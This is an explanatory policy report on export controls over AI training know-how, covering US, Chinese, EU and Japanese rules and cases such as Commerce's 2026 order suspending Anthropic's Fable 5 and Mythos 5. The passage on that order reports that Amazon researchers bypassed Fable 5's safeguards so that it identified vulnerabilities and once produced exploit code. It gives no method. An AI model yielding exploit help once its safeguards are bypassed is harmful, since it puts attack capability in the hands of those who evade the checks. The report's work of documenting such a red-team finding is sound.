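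Americans also need a licence to support military intelligence in those countries, or the development of weapons of mass destruction, even if they use no technology that the EAR cover. Support includes a contract, service or job that the American knows may help with either. This rule is the closest the EAR come to controlling technical assistance as such, because an engineer could break it by explaining a published paper.

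BIS applied these rules to AI training in guidance issued on 13 May 2025. It warned that an exporter may need a licence to send advanced chips to a data-centre operator that will train models for a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, if the exporter knows that the models are for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It gave the same warning about changing the use of chips already abroad, and about Americans whose work may assist such training. The warning to Americans covers an engineer who advises on such training over a video call.

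The guidance does not restrict ordinary model training for Chinese companies, such as helping a laboratory train a general-purpose chatbot, unless the developer providing the help knows about a prohibited use. Nvidia's alleged help to DeepSeek would probably have passed this test had the guidance existed in 2024, because DeepSeek then appeared to be a civilian laboratory. The test is difficult to apply to general-purpose models because the same model can summarise customer complaints or intercepted messages, and its developer may not know who will use it.

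### Four transfers

An engineer in California needs no licence to explain DeepSeek's technical report to a team in Shanghai, whoever employs the team, because the report is public. The engineer would need one, however, if they knew the team was training a model for military intelligence. An answer that goes beyond the report, such as why the engineer's own company uses a different schedule, may disclose unpublished technology. That technology would still be EAR99 in most cases and would need a licence only for a restricted recipient or use.

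In the second case, the engineer's company sends private configuration files and training logs to its joint venture in Shanghai. Neither partner is on a restricted-party list, and the venture makes shopping assistants. The configuration files are probably technology, since they contain the settings for a particular model. Whether the logs are is less clear, because much of a log only records that a run was working normally. Both are most likely EAR99, so the company probably doesn't need a licence. It should still check whether the files contain source code or chip information that another entry covers.

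If a listed company owned half of the same venture, the transfer could go ahead in December 2026, provided that the files stayed with the venture. If the suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends as scheduled, logs sent from 10 January would need a licence. A two-year support contract could therefore become unlawful to perform after a few weeks, even if the venture's ownership and work had not changed.

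Suppose a Chinese engineer, still paid by an unlisted telecommunications group, spends a year in California on a developer's training team and hears everything the team discusses. Each disclosure of unpublished technology to the engineer is a deemed export to China, but it requires no licence if the technology is EAR99. Even technology about advanced AI chips may not require one. In its 2023 chip rules, BIS exempted deemed exports from the licence requirement it had created for such technology, so American chip companies did not need a new licence for each Chinese engineer on their staff. Other controls can still apply.

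The answer would probably be different if the engineer's employer were on the Entity List. The listing applies to the company and not to Chinese citizens in general, but a secondee learns on the employer's behalf and is expected to return to it, so the developer would find it hard to argue that it had taught only the individual. An engineer who had resigned from the listed company and moved to California permanently would be in a much stronger position, even with the same nationality and training.

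Finally, suppose the American engineer tunes training code for a company on the Entity List. If the engineer writes improved source code in California and sends it to the company, the developer is exporting software to a listed party and needs a licence. Explaining unpublished improvements over the phone would probably need one too. Logging in to the company's servers and typing the changes there would make little difference, since the code would still travel from California to China.

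The need for a licence is uncertain when little information seems to move. An engineer who runs the listed company's own tests and reports only that "version B is faster" looks more like someone providing a service than someone releasing technology, and BIS has generally treated services as outside the EAR when they transfer neither technology nor software. Help from an employee of the developer's Paris office might also be outside the EAR if it drew only on work done in France and public papers. Code for Huawei's Ascend chips would raise a further problem, because BIS warned in May 2025 that those chips were probably made in violation of US export rules, and the EAR prohibit people from using or servicing an item when they know of such a violation.

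### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without adding anything to the control list. BIS has fairly often sent these "is informed" letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued one covering an AI model and applied it to Anthropic's own staff.

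On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence to export either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located". The letter covered deemed exports and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

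The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and that the order covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code for exploiting the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the bypass as far more serious and said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House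 committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the threat justified the order.

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds. One was a section of ECRA that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was the military-intelligence rule, under which BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion. That rule concerns China, Russia and a few other countries, whereas the letter applied to every foreign person. Commerce could argue that the rule's wording covers users in allied countries because they could pass material on to one of the named countries, but it is hard to see how every Canadian customer and every British employee of Anthropic posed that risk.

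#### Staff who handle weights and customers who see answers

The case for treating access as a release was much stronger for some of Anthropic's employees than for its customers, because an engineer who works with the weights has access to the model itself. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the weights the cleanest fit for export-control law, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that access to them is probably a release of technology. Under this reading, Anthropic could need a licence before letting a French engineer in San Francisco copy a checkpoint. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could exclude the researchers needed to fix the security problem and would make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

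A customer sends the model a question and gets back an answer without seeing its weights, design or source code. Under BIS's older opinions on cloud computing, remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, and that bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had the power.

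The government's best reply is that access to Fable might amount to a slow transfer of technology if a foreign laboratory can copy some of the model's abilities from its answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, from which a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code. The EAR still do not treat giving somebody object code in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive for an ordinary user with a few questions, but less so for a laboratory that makes millions of queries to copy the model. However, a rule aimed at that laboratory would not have required Anthropic to cut off everyone else.

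Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer could itself be technology if it contains information needed to develop controlled software for cyberattacks. The same reasoning would cover a model's explanation of an unpublished chip design to a foreign user. However, this would justify controlling particular answers, whereas Lutnick named the models in his letter and did not say which controlled items their answers would help to build.

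Many of Anthropic's foreign employees presumably used Fable 5 much as customers did, to write code or summarise documents, and the answers they received were not model weights any more than customers' answers were. An order with a firmer legal basis could have restricted foreign employees' access to the weights without limiting anyone's access to the chatbot. But it would not have addressed the government's stated concern, which was about what users could get the model to do.

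#### Partial release, lifting and the lawsuit

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, without a licence, to a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

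Oddly, this let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but still required a licence for them to use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. Both versions share one underlying model, so controlling the weights this way would have made little sense. Lutnick seems instead to have been regulating access to two products, which is the use of export-control law that the EAR supports least.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new safety filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. According to a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, Lutnick ended the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

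Legion LegalTech, an American customer with developers in Canada, had already sued. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that no entry on the control list covered access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the company dropped the case after access returned. So the court never decided whether using a model is an export, or whether Commerce could restrict a model in this way.

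Kessler told the House committee that BIS consults other departments when it considers a licence application, but does not necessarily do so before it sends an "is informed" letter. He also said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit the spread of models if the companies did not cooperate voluntarily. BIS could try using these letters for training know-how too, for example by telling a developer that it needs a licence to teach a particular method to a foreign partner's secondees.

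Such a letter might stand up better in court than the one to Anthropic. A developer that explains an unpublished method to a secondee plainly reveals something, so the government would not have to argue that a chatbot's answer is a release. It would still have to show that there was an unacceptable risk of diversion, or that the method was an emerging technology essential to national security. It would also have to know about the method and that the developer was about to teach it.

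## How does China control the export of its own training know-how?

China has gone further than the United States towards controlling training know-how directly. In October 2026 it proposed to restrict the methods behind its most capable models. Since then, companies have had to register before selling those methods to a foreign buyer or licensing them for use abroad.

### The catalogue and the dual-use lists

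Companies may not export technologies that China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export lists as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those it lists as restricted. The catalogue is one of China's three main export-control lists, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The other two, like the EAR, cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

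The government can put a technology in the catalogue even if it has no military use, and can restrict it to protect national security, the public interest or public morality, among other reasons. In July 2025 it added methods for making battery materials and extracting lithium, which CSET takes as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them. If a technology has military uses, the dual-use rules apply, according to the 2023 notice that accompanied the catalogue.

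The two systems also define an export differently. The catalogue concerns technology that leaves China. China's Export Control Law, which governs dual-use items, also applies when a Chinese citizen or company provides a controlled item to a foreigner, which is something like the American deemed export.

The licensing procedure for restricted technology could slow a joint venture. The Chinese partner must obtain preliminary approval before starting substantive negotiations with a foreign company, and a licence after the two sign a contract.

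### What the October draft would restrict

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry jointly published Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. For the largest or most capable models, the draft would restrict exports of weights, checkpoints, source code, architecture and training optimisation. The US control on weights, now withdrawn, did not cover training methods.

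Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft's annex item by item. The restriction would apply to a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top 10 on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

DeepSeek-V3 is well below the first two thresholds. The ranking test could still cover a model like it, because better methods raise a model's rank without raising its computing bill. But a model's rank can change during a contract. If a model ranked ninth when its developer sent the first training files to a foreign partner and fourteenth when it sent more a year later, the developer might need a licence for the first batch but not the second.

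The draft does not name any models. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists three with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top 10.

Other entries in the draft cover data, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and hardware.

| Technology | Condition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
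| Models trained on "core data", which Chinese law considers most vital to the state | The developer offers the model as a service | Prohibited |
| Models trained on "important data", the next level down | The developer offers the model as a service | Restricted |
| Advanced agents | Any of: planning at least 20 steps, coordinating at least 60 agents or using at least 200 tools, all with set success rates | Restricted |
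| High-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Built specially or mainly for that use | Prohibited |
| AI chip design | Manufacturing at 14 nanometres or below, or advanced packaging | Restricted |
| Computing clusters | More than 10,000 accelerator chips | Restricted |

The entry for clusters comes closest to covering the skills of an experienced training team. According to 荣, it includes methods for keeping a training run going when chips fail and for scheduling traffic between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on far fewer than 10,000 chips, so its methods would not have met the condition for clusters. They could still have counted as training optimisation if V3 had been in the top 10.

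荣 thinks the chip entries are mainly meant to stop foreign companies from using joint ventures to obtain Chinese designs. Companies could still sell the finished chips abroad.

### What would stay open

The draft excludes technology that is already public, for instance through open-source release or academic papers. A Chinese engineer could explain DeepSeek's technical report to anyone, as an American engineer can under the EAR. But a developer would need a licence to publish the weights of a new model that met one of the thresholds, although the government would grant it automatically.

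The control would apply only if a restricted technology moved from China to another country, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said when the draft came out. Foreign customers could therefore use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface without a licence. The developer would need a licence to install the same model on a foreign customer's servers. Installing it on the developer's own cloud abroad could qualify for an automatic licence.

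Automatic licensing would also cover several kinds of work for which Chinese companies depend on other countries, including making chips in foreign factories, running their own data centres abroad and doing joint research with overseas resources. According to the spokesperson, companies could export in these cases almost as soon as they had filed the paperwork.

The provision for joint research could matter a great deal to AI partnerships. If a Chinese developer and a technology group in Abu Dhabi trained a model together on the group's Nvidia chips, the developer would get computing power that it would struggle to obtain at home, and the group's engineers would learn how the developer trains models. The project might well count as joint research using overseas resources, in which case Beijing would let the know-how leave China with little delay. The spokesperson did not say how much a foreign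 partner could learn before officials would stop treating the project as joint research.

### The registration duty already in force

The restrictions are still proposals, but Announcement No. 48 also created a duty to register exports that took effect on the day of publication. It lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. The announcement requires a company to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies in one of these ways:

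1. transferring ownership of the technology to a party abroad, for example by selling a patent;
2. licensing technology in China for use abroad;
3. changing the owner or actual controller of technology in China to a foreign party;
4. any other case that the ministry names, for instance in a notice.

The company must identify the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. It must also register exports that it had begun but not finished by 16 October, and decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. Registration gives officials advance notice of deals but, unlike a licence, does not require the company to wait for their approval.

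Companies seem to be interpreting the duty broadly. Token Runner reports that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says DeepSeek has registered too. Open-source release plausibly falls under the second of the three triggers, though it isn't named in any of them, because it normally comes with a licence that people abroad can use.

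The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November. They had not published a final list when Token Runner checked on 28 October, and the list is probably still a draft in early December. The previous full revision took about a year, from a draft at the end of 2022 to a final version in December 2023. The law firm Han Kun notes that during that revision the ministries deleted further entries and narrowed some of the new ones after hearing from industry, so the AI thresholds could change too.

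### Would a secondment count?

Suppose a Chinese developer sends an engineer to Singapore for a year to help a telecommunications group train its own model. The developer still owns its technology, and nobody abroad has gained control of it. If the developer has not licensed anything, the posting alone matches none of the three named triggers, though the ministry could add secondments under the fourth trigger.

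The two companies would probably sign a contract. If it let the group keep using the developer's unpublished training methods, the developer would be licensing technology for use abroad and should register if the methods are on the list. A contract that mentioned only the engineer's time would be harder to classify, even if the group's staff learned the same methods.

China's general regulations on technology imports and exports are broader than the registration duty. They cover transfers out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and expressly include technical services and the transfer of technical secrets. An engineer teaching unpublished methods under a service contract fits that description fairly well. Once the final catalogue is in force, the developer would probably need a licence for the secondment if the methods were restricted.

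The government's treatment of solar power supports this reading. The spokesperson said that solar technology often leaves China when companies install, adjust or upgrade production lines abroad, and that companies doing such work must apply for a technology export licence. Fixing a foreign partner's training run is similar work, though the spokesperson did not mention AI engineers.

China has written a clearer control on technical help for rare earths under its dual-use rules. Announcement No. 62 of 2025 covers the know-how for adjusting, maintaining, repairing and upgrading production lines. It treats Chinese citizens, as well as companies, as exporters. It also requires a licence for otherwise uncontrolled services if the provider knows they will substantially help rare-earth production abroad. In November 2025, China suspended the measure for a year as part of a trade truce with the United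 States. A similar rule for AI would cover the engineer in Singapore much more clearly.

The draft would also be hard to apply in two other cases. If the engineer resigned and took a job with the group, the developer would not be transferring anything, although the group would get the same skill. If the group sent a trainee to Beijing, the trainee would learn the methods inside China and take them home at the end of the year. The technology would have left China, but it would be hard to say who exported it, or when.

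The authorities can also discourage people from travelling. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The following month, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports describe informal restrictions, and neither gives the number of people affected. If such restrictions are common, they could prevent secondments that the catalogue does not clearly cover.

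### Manus

Beijing intervened in Meta's purchase of Manus before it had the draft. Manus, an AI agent developed in China, attracted wide attention in the spring of 2025. According to 荣, the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese government departments began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus said in August that it was independent again.

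Officials barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China while reviewing the deal, the *Financial Times* reported in March 2026. That is the most direct limit on AI staff travel reported so far. The ban would have kept the founders within reach of investigators and stopped them from working alongside Meta's engineers in Singapore or California.

The order could return the company to its previous owners but could not remove anything Meta's engineers had learned. If the two teams shared code or discussed their methods between December and April, Meta's staff would have kept the tacit knowledge they gained. How much the teams shared is not public.

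The registration duty might have given Beijing an earlier warning if it had existed in 2025. Any transfer of code from Manus's Chinese company to the new headquarters in Singapore would have counted as a transfer of ownership abroad. The later sale to Meta could also have counted, as a change of controller, if some of the technology was still in China. But the duty applies only to listed technology, and it is not clear that Manus's agent would have met any of the draft's conditions. And nobody would have had to register if the staff had moved to Singapore and written new code there.

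荣 credits the case with pushing China towards its new controls on AI exports. 荣 also cites the Fudan Development Institute, a Shanghai think tank, which described the company's approach as going abroad by "taking a bath", meaning shedding its Chinese origins before a sale.

### TikTok's American joint venture

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, reached a different outcome by keeping its technology and licensing it. In August 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology to its export-control catalogue, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to export the algorithm that chooses what each user sees. A 2024 American law then required ByteDance to give up control of the business or face a ban.

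The companies settled the matter in January 2026 by forming TikTok USDS Joint Venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15 per cent, and other investors hold the rest.

ByteDance owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture. In September 2025, Wang Jingtao, a senior Chinese internet regulator, described this part of the plan as licensing the right to use the algorithm and other intellectual property. The joint venture said it would retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data, and that the algorithm would be secured in Oracle's American cloud by Oracle. The venture also decides which content to allow. ByteDance's side still runs advertising and online shopping and keeps the American app connected to TikTok in other countries.

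To retrain the algorithm, the venture's engineers need working code, a supply of suitable data and enough skill to notice when the new version is worse. They may not need to know how to design its successor. The terms of the licence are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the engineers can read and change all of the source code or whether ByteDance helps when something goes wrong. If ByteDance supplies improved versions, the venture will keep depending on it. Otherwise, its engineers will have to learn to make their own improvements, which would leave them with more of the know-how.

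The licence satisfied Beijing's interest in keeping ownership of the algorithm, but it is hard to reconcile with the American law, which rules out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" between the American business and ByteDance. President Trump determined in September 2025 that the plan met the law's requirements, but critics in Congress doubted that ByteDance could keep licensing the algorithm without some cooperation over how it works.

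TikTok's algorithm recommends videos, so the large-model entry in the October draft is not aimed at it. Today, a similar deal for one of China's largest language models would have to be registered as a licence for use abroad. Once the draft became final, the deal would need an export licence unless the model was already public.

### Beijing's reasons and other explanations

The Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson said the AI controls were meant mainly to keep the technology safe and controllable and to encourage open-source release and cooperation. The spokesperson warned that some of the listed tools could be used to attack critical infrastructure, and that they could endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. The spokesperson also said the revision was routine and did not target any country.

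The security argument is convincing for some entries, such as AI that writes malicious code, but less so for the large-model thresholds. A criminal could use a restricted model through an app without the developer needing a licence, and could download its weights once the developer had released them. The draft would mostly restrict foreigners' ability to build or own such models.

Chinese supporters of the draft also give economic reasons. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that updating the catalogue helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* had reported that regulators were asking AI companies how to keep Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and leading start-ups. The talks also covered limits on foreigners downloading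 model weights, according to OODAloop's summary of the report, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The draft's automatic licences for open-source release suggest that the companies, or officials who favour openness, won at least part of that argument.

In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) predicted a similar approach in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, with China releasing basic models freely, reviewing the most capable ones and keeping the most sensitive at home. They argue that China supports open weights partly to make up for its shortage of computing power. That would also explain why the draft is lenient on joint research with overseas resources.

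Foreign analysts have focused more on the rivalry with Washington. Trade-policy analyst Wendy Cutler said the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and that the United States might soon retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). In the same report, Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics pointed out that an export control is usually not a ban. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) that the draft could be a response to Western countries' own demands for sovereignty over AI and other technologies.

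The licensing decisions will be better evidence of Beijing's priorities than the spokesperson's statement. If officials approve joint training projects that bring in foreign chips but refuse similar projects that bring in only money, access to computing power would look like a stronger motive than safety.

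## Which laws control technical assistance and the movement of staff?

China's general regulations on technology exports explicitly cover technical services. The United States has similar laws, but it wrote them for weapons and nuclear energy. Under these laws, an engineer may need permission to give advice even without transferring any equipment or files. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control some of the same activity through rules on advice and on the people who give or receive it.

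### Help with weapons

The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control "defense articles" (the weapons, military equipment and related software on the US Munitions List) and "defense services". Under eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service*, a company performs a defense service if it helps a foreign person design, test, repair, operate or use a defense article, including through training. Instructing foreign forces is also a defense service, even if the instruction is informal or by correspondence course.

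The company normally needs the State Department to approve a technical assistance agreement, a contract that sets out who will help whom and with what. CustomsMobile's *§ 124.2* exempts training in the basic operation and maintenance of equipment that the recipient obtained lawfully.

Published information is mostly outside the EAR, but an engineer who uses only published information can still break the arms rules, which come closer than any other US rule to controlling tacit knowledge. A 1999 report by a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, available on GovInfo, explains the State Department's view that giving a foreigner an encyclopaedia article needs no licence. In the same view, an experienced engineer who hands over that article during a technical discussion may be performing a defense service, because knowing which article to choose is itself expertise.

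An engineer who helped a foreign army train a model to guide its missiles would therefore very likely need permission, even if all the advice came from DeepSeek's technical report, while one who helped an online shop train a chatbot would not. Cases in between are harder to judge. Teaching an army unit to train a logistics model might count as military training, but helping a civilian laboratory with a general-purpose model probably wouldn't fall under any control, even if the army later used the model.

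In July 2024, the State Department (2024) proposed a new definition of "defense service" after looking for uncontrolled activities that could give a foreign country "a critical military or intelligence advantage". The proposed wording, as quoted by National Law Review, would add consulting to the assistance covered. The old definition was still in the regulations in June 2026.

### How a satellite launch became a rocket review

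On 15 February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket crashed into a hillside 22 seconds after launch, destroying the American satellite Intelsat 708. The State Department had licensed the satellite's maker, Space Systems/Loral, to send it to China for the launch. One condition was that Loral give its Chinese counterparts no technical assistance that might help them improve their rockets.

The Chinese investigators blamed a broken wire in the rocket's guidance platform. Insurers had paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese launch failures, and they wanted outsiders to check this explanation before they covered another launch. China's state launch company asked a Loral vice-president, Wah Lim, to lead the review. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, Daimler-Benz and Loral's competitor Hughes, along with several retired experts. The group met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing, and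 in May it sent China a report of about 200 pages without showing it to the US government first.

The reviewers pointed out that the broken wire did not explain all the flight data, named two other places where the fault could be, and recommended tests for all three. They did not supply a better guidance system. About ten days after receiving the report, the Chinese engineers began testing one of the alternatives, which they had dismissed during the Beijing meetings, and the fault turned out to be there. An experienced engineer who tells an AI team where else to look for the cause of a failed training run gives the same sort of help.

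US agencies disagreed about the harm. The CIA, which considered only ballistic missiles, found that the report had disclosed no significant missile technology or know-how. The Defense Department called the review "a serious export control violation" and expected it to make Chinese missiles more reliable. In 1998 a team from several agencies was most worried that China had been exposed to Western methods of diagnosing failures, although it thought China was unlikely to use this guidance system in future intercontinental missiles.

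Loral said that the Chinese had found the fault alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The timing of the tests makes that hard to accept. The Chinese engineers might still have found it later without help, since their own flight data did not fit their first explanation. China later reported 28 successful launches in a row, but this is weak evidence of the review's effect because China made many other changes to its rockets and quality control.

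On 11 April, members of Loral's security committee agreed that the State Department should approve any report before it went to China, but nobody told Lim. Loral's technology-control manager then wrongly told the reviewers that they could freely discuss public information. The Defense Department learned of the report only because one of its analysts read about it in a trade newspaper.

Loral settled in January 2002 for $20 million, without admitting or denying the charges. The State Department's *Consent Agreement Between U.S. Department of State and Space Systems/Loral, Inc* let the company spend $6 million of that sum on compliance. Loral also had to appoint an outside compliance official and accept that a defense service can consist entirely of public information.

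Hughes had already run into similar trouble after two of its satellites were lost on Chinese rockets, in 1992 and 1995. Its engineers concluded that the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite during launch, had failed both times, and they told the Chinese how to correct it. The Cox committee's chapter on Hughes, also on GovInfo, describes confusion over who could approve these disclosures. Hughes said that a Defense Department monitor had cleared them after the first failure, but the monitor doubted this and had no power to widen the licence. After the second failure, a Commerce Department official approved the disclosures in the mistaken belief that the fairing was part of the satellite. It was part of the rocket, and advice on improving the rocket needed a State Department licence.

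The military value of this help is also disputed. China's missiles did not use fairings at the time, though a future submarine-launched missile might have used them. In a rebuttal reproduced by FAS (1999), the Chinese side said it had plenty of experience with fairings and had not reinforced this one. In March 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million penalty for 123 charges covering the 1995 and 1996 failures and other matters, according to a State Department statement published by SpaceNews. That is about $260,000 a charge. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$200 million penalty for hundreds of export violations* reports that the defence company RTX settled 750 violations in 2024 at a similar rate, for $200 million, half of it suspended.

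The same sequence could occur under the H200 rule. An exporter gets a licence for the chips, the customer's training run fails, and both companies have a commercial reason to find out why. Loral needed a separate licence to help at that point, but a chip company usually would not need one to give ordinary training advice to an unlisted Chinese customer.

### Help with reactors

American rules on nuclear assistance, known as Part 810, also apply to civilian work. The Atomic Energy Act requires permission from the Secretary of Energy to take part, even indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad, which means plutonium and certain kinds of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Ordinary power reactors produce plutonium, so an engineer who helps a foreign electricity company with its reactors may need permission.

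The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference* page confirms that the rules cover "the transfer of knowledge and expertise" as well as documents. Whether an engineer needs specific authorisation depends mainly on the country. The department has given general permission for most work with approved countries. Work with any other country, including China, needs specific authorisation, which requires the State Department's agreement and consultation with three other agencies. Work on the most sensitive subjects, such as uranium enrichment, needs specific authorisation for every country.

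Under eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities*, an American nuclear plant can share technology with an employee from an unapproved country without applying for permission for that person individually. The employee must sign a confidentiality agreement and pass the checks for unescorted access to the plant, and the employer must report the arrangement.

#### The consultant who recruited other consultants

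Szuhsiung Ho, also known as Allen Ho, was a naturalised American nuclear engineer who consulted for China General Nuclear Power Company, the largest in China's nuclear power industry. From 1997 to 2016, he helped the company find nuclear experts in the United States who could save it time and research costs. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*, Ho signed contracts with these experts and helped arrange their pay and travel to China. They worked on small reactors, fuel assemblies, detectors inside the reactor core and computer codes.

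The indictment alleged that in 2009 Ho told potential recruits the aim was for China to design and make its own instruments once the project was over, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer, China General Nuclear Power Company and Energy Technology International*. Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017 to conspiring to help produce special nuclear material abroad without authorisation, and received two years in prison and a $20,000 fine. He had faced up to ten years on the plea, Federal Times' *Engineer pleads guilty to conspiracy to build Chinese reactors* (2017) reported. CNN (2017) called the prosecution rare.

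Somebody could do much the same in AI without breaking the EAR. A recruiter could hire American training engineers to advise an unlisted civilian laboratory in Shanghai, and neither the recruiter nor the engineers would need a licence as long as the advice was public or EAR99.

### Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines technical assistance broadly, to include instruction, advice, training, consulting and passing on working knowledge or skills, whether in writing or over the phone. But its authorisation rules cover only assistance related to items on the EU's dual-use list that are meant for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use in illegally exported military goods. A provider needs authorisation if the authorities warn it of such a use. If it already knows of the use, it must tell the authorities, who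 decide whether to require authorisation.

The rule can apply to a secondment within the EU because it covers help given to a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the EU, as Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force* explains. According to ESU ULiège's *List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance*, a university laboratory that teaches a visiting researcher to work with a listed item must notify the authorities or get an authorisation if it knows about one of the prohibited uses.

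A late-2025 update to the EU list added some advanced computing chips, so help with running them could now fall under the rule. If a French engineer tuned a training run on such chips for a Chinese military laboratory, the main doubt would be whether the EU's arms embargo on China counts under the rule, because it rests on a political declaration from 1989. The same help for a Chinese maker of shopping assistants would need no permission.

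National governments decide on authorisations and set the penalties, and some go further than the EU requires. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) shows that they differ on whether an exporter who only suspects a prohibited use needs an authorisation to export unlisted items, including technology. Fifteen countries require one and Belgium partly does, while the other 11, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, do not. A company with such a suspicion could therefore need permission to email a data recipe from Vienna but not from Paris. In December 2025, Flanders adopted a new decree covering technical assistance as well as exports.

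### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan requires a licence to give listed technology to anyone who is not a resident of Japan. This rule used to stop applying to foreign engineers once they became residents, which happened after six months in Japan or on taking a job there. Since May 2022, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has also required a licence to give listed technology to residents under strong foreign influence. These include people who must follow the orders of a foreign employer, people who get at least a quarter of their income from a foreign government, and people acting on a foreign government's instructions. The requirement applies regardless of nationality, so it can cover Japanese citizens.

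The rule about foreign employers applies readily to secondments. If a Chinese telecommunications group sent an engineer to a Tokyo laboratory and kept paying the engineer, the laboratory would need a licence before teaching them any listed technology. METI makes an exception if the group agrees that the laboratory's instructions take priority over its own. This condition is easy to meet and does not stop the engineer from taking home what they have learned.

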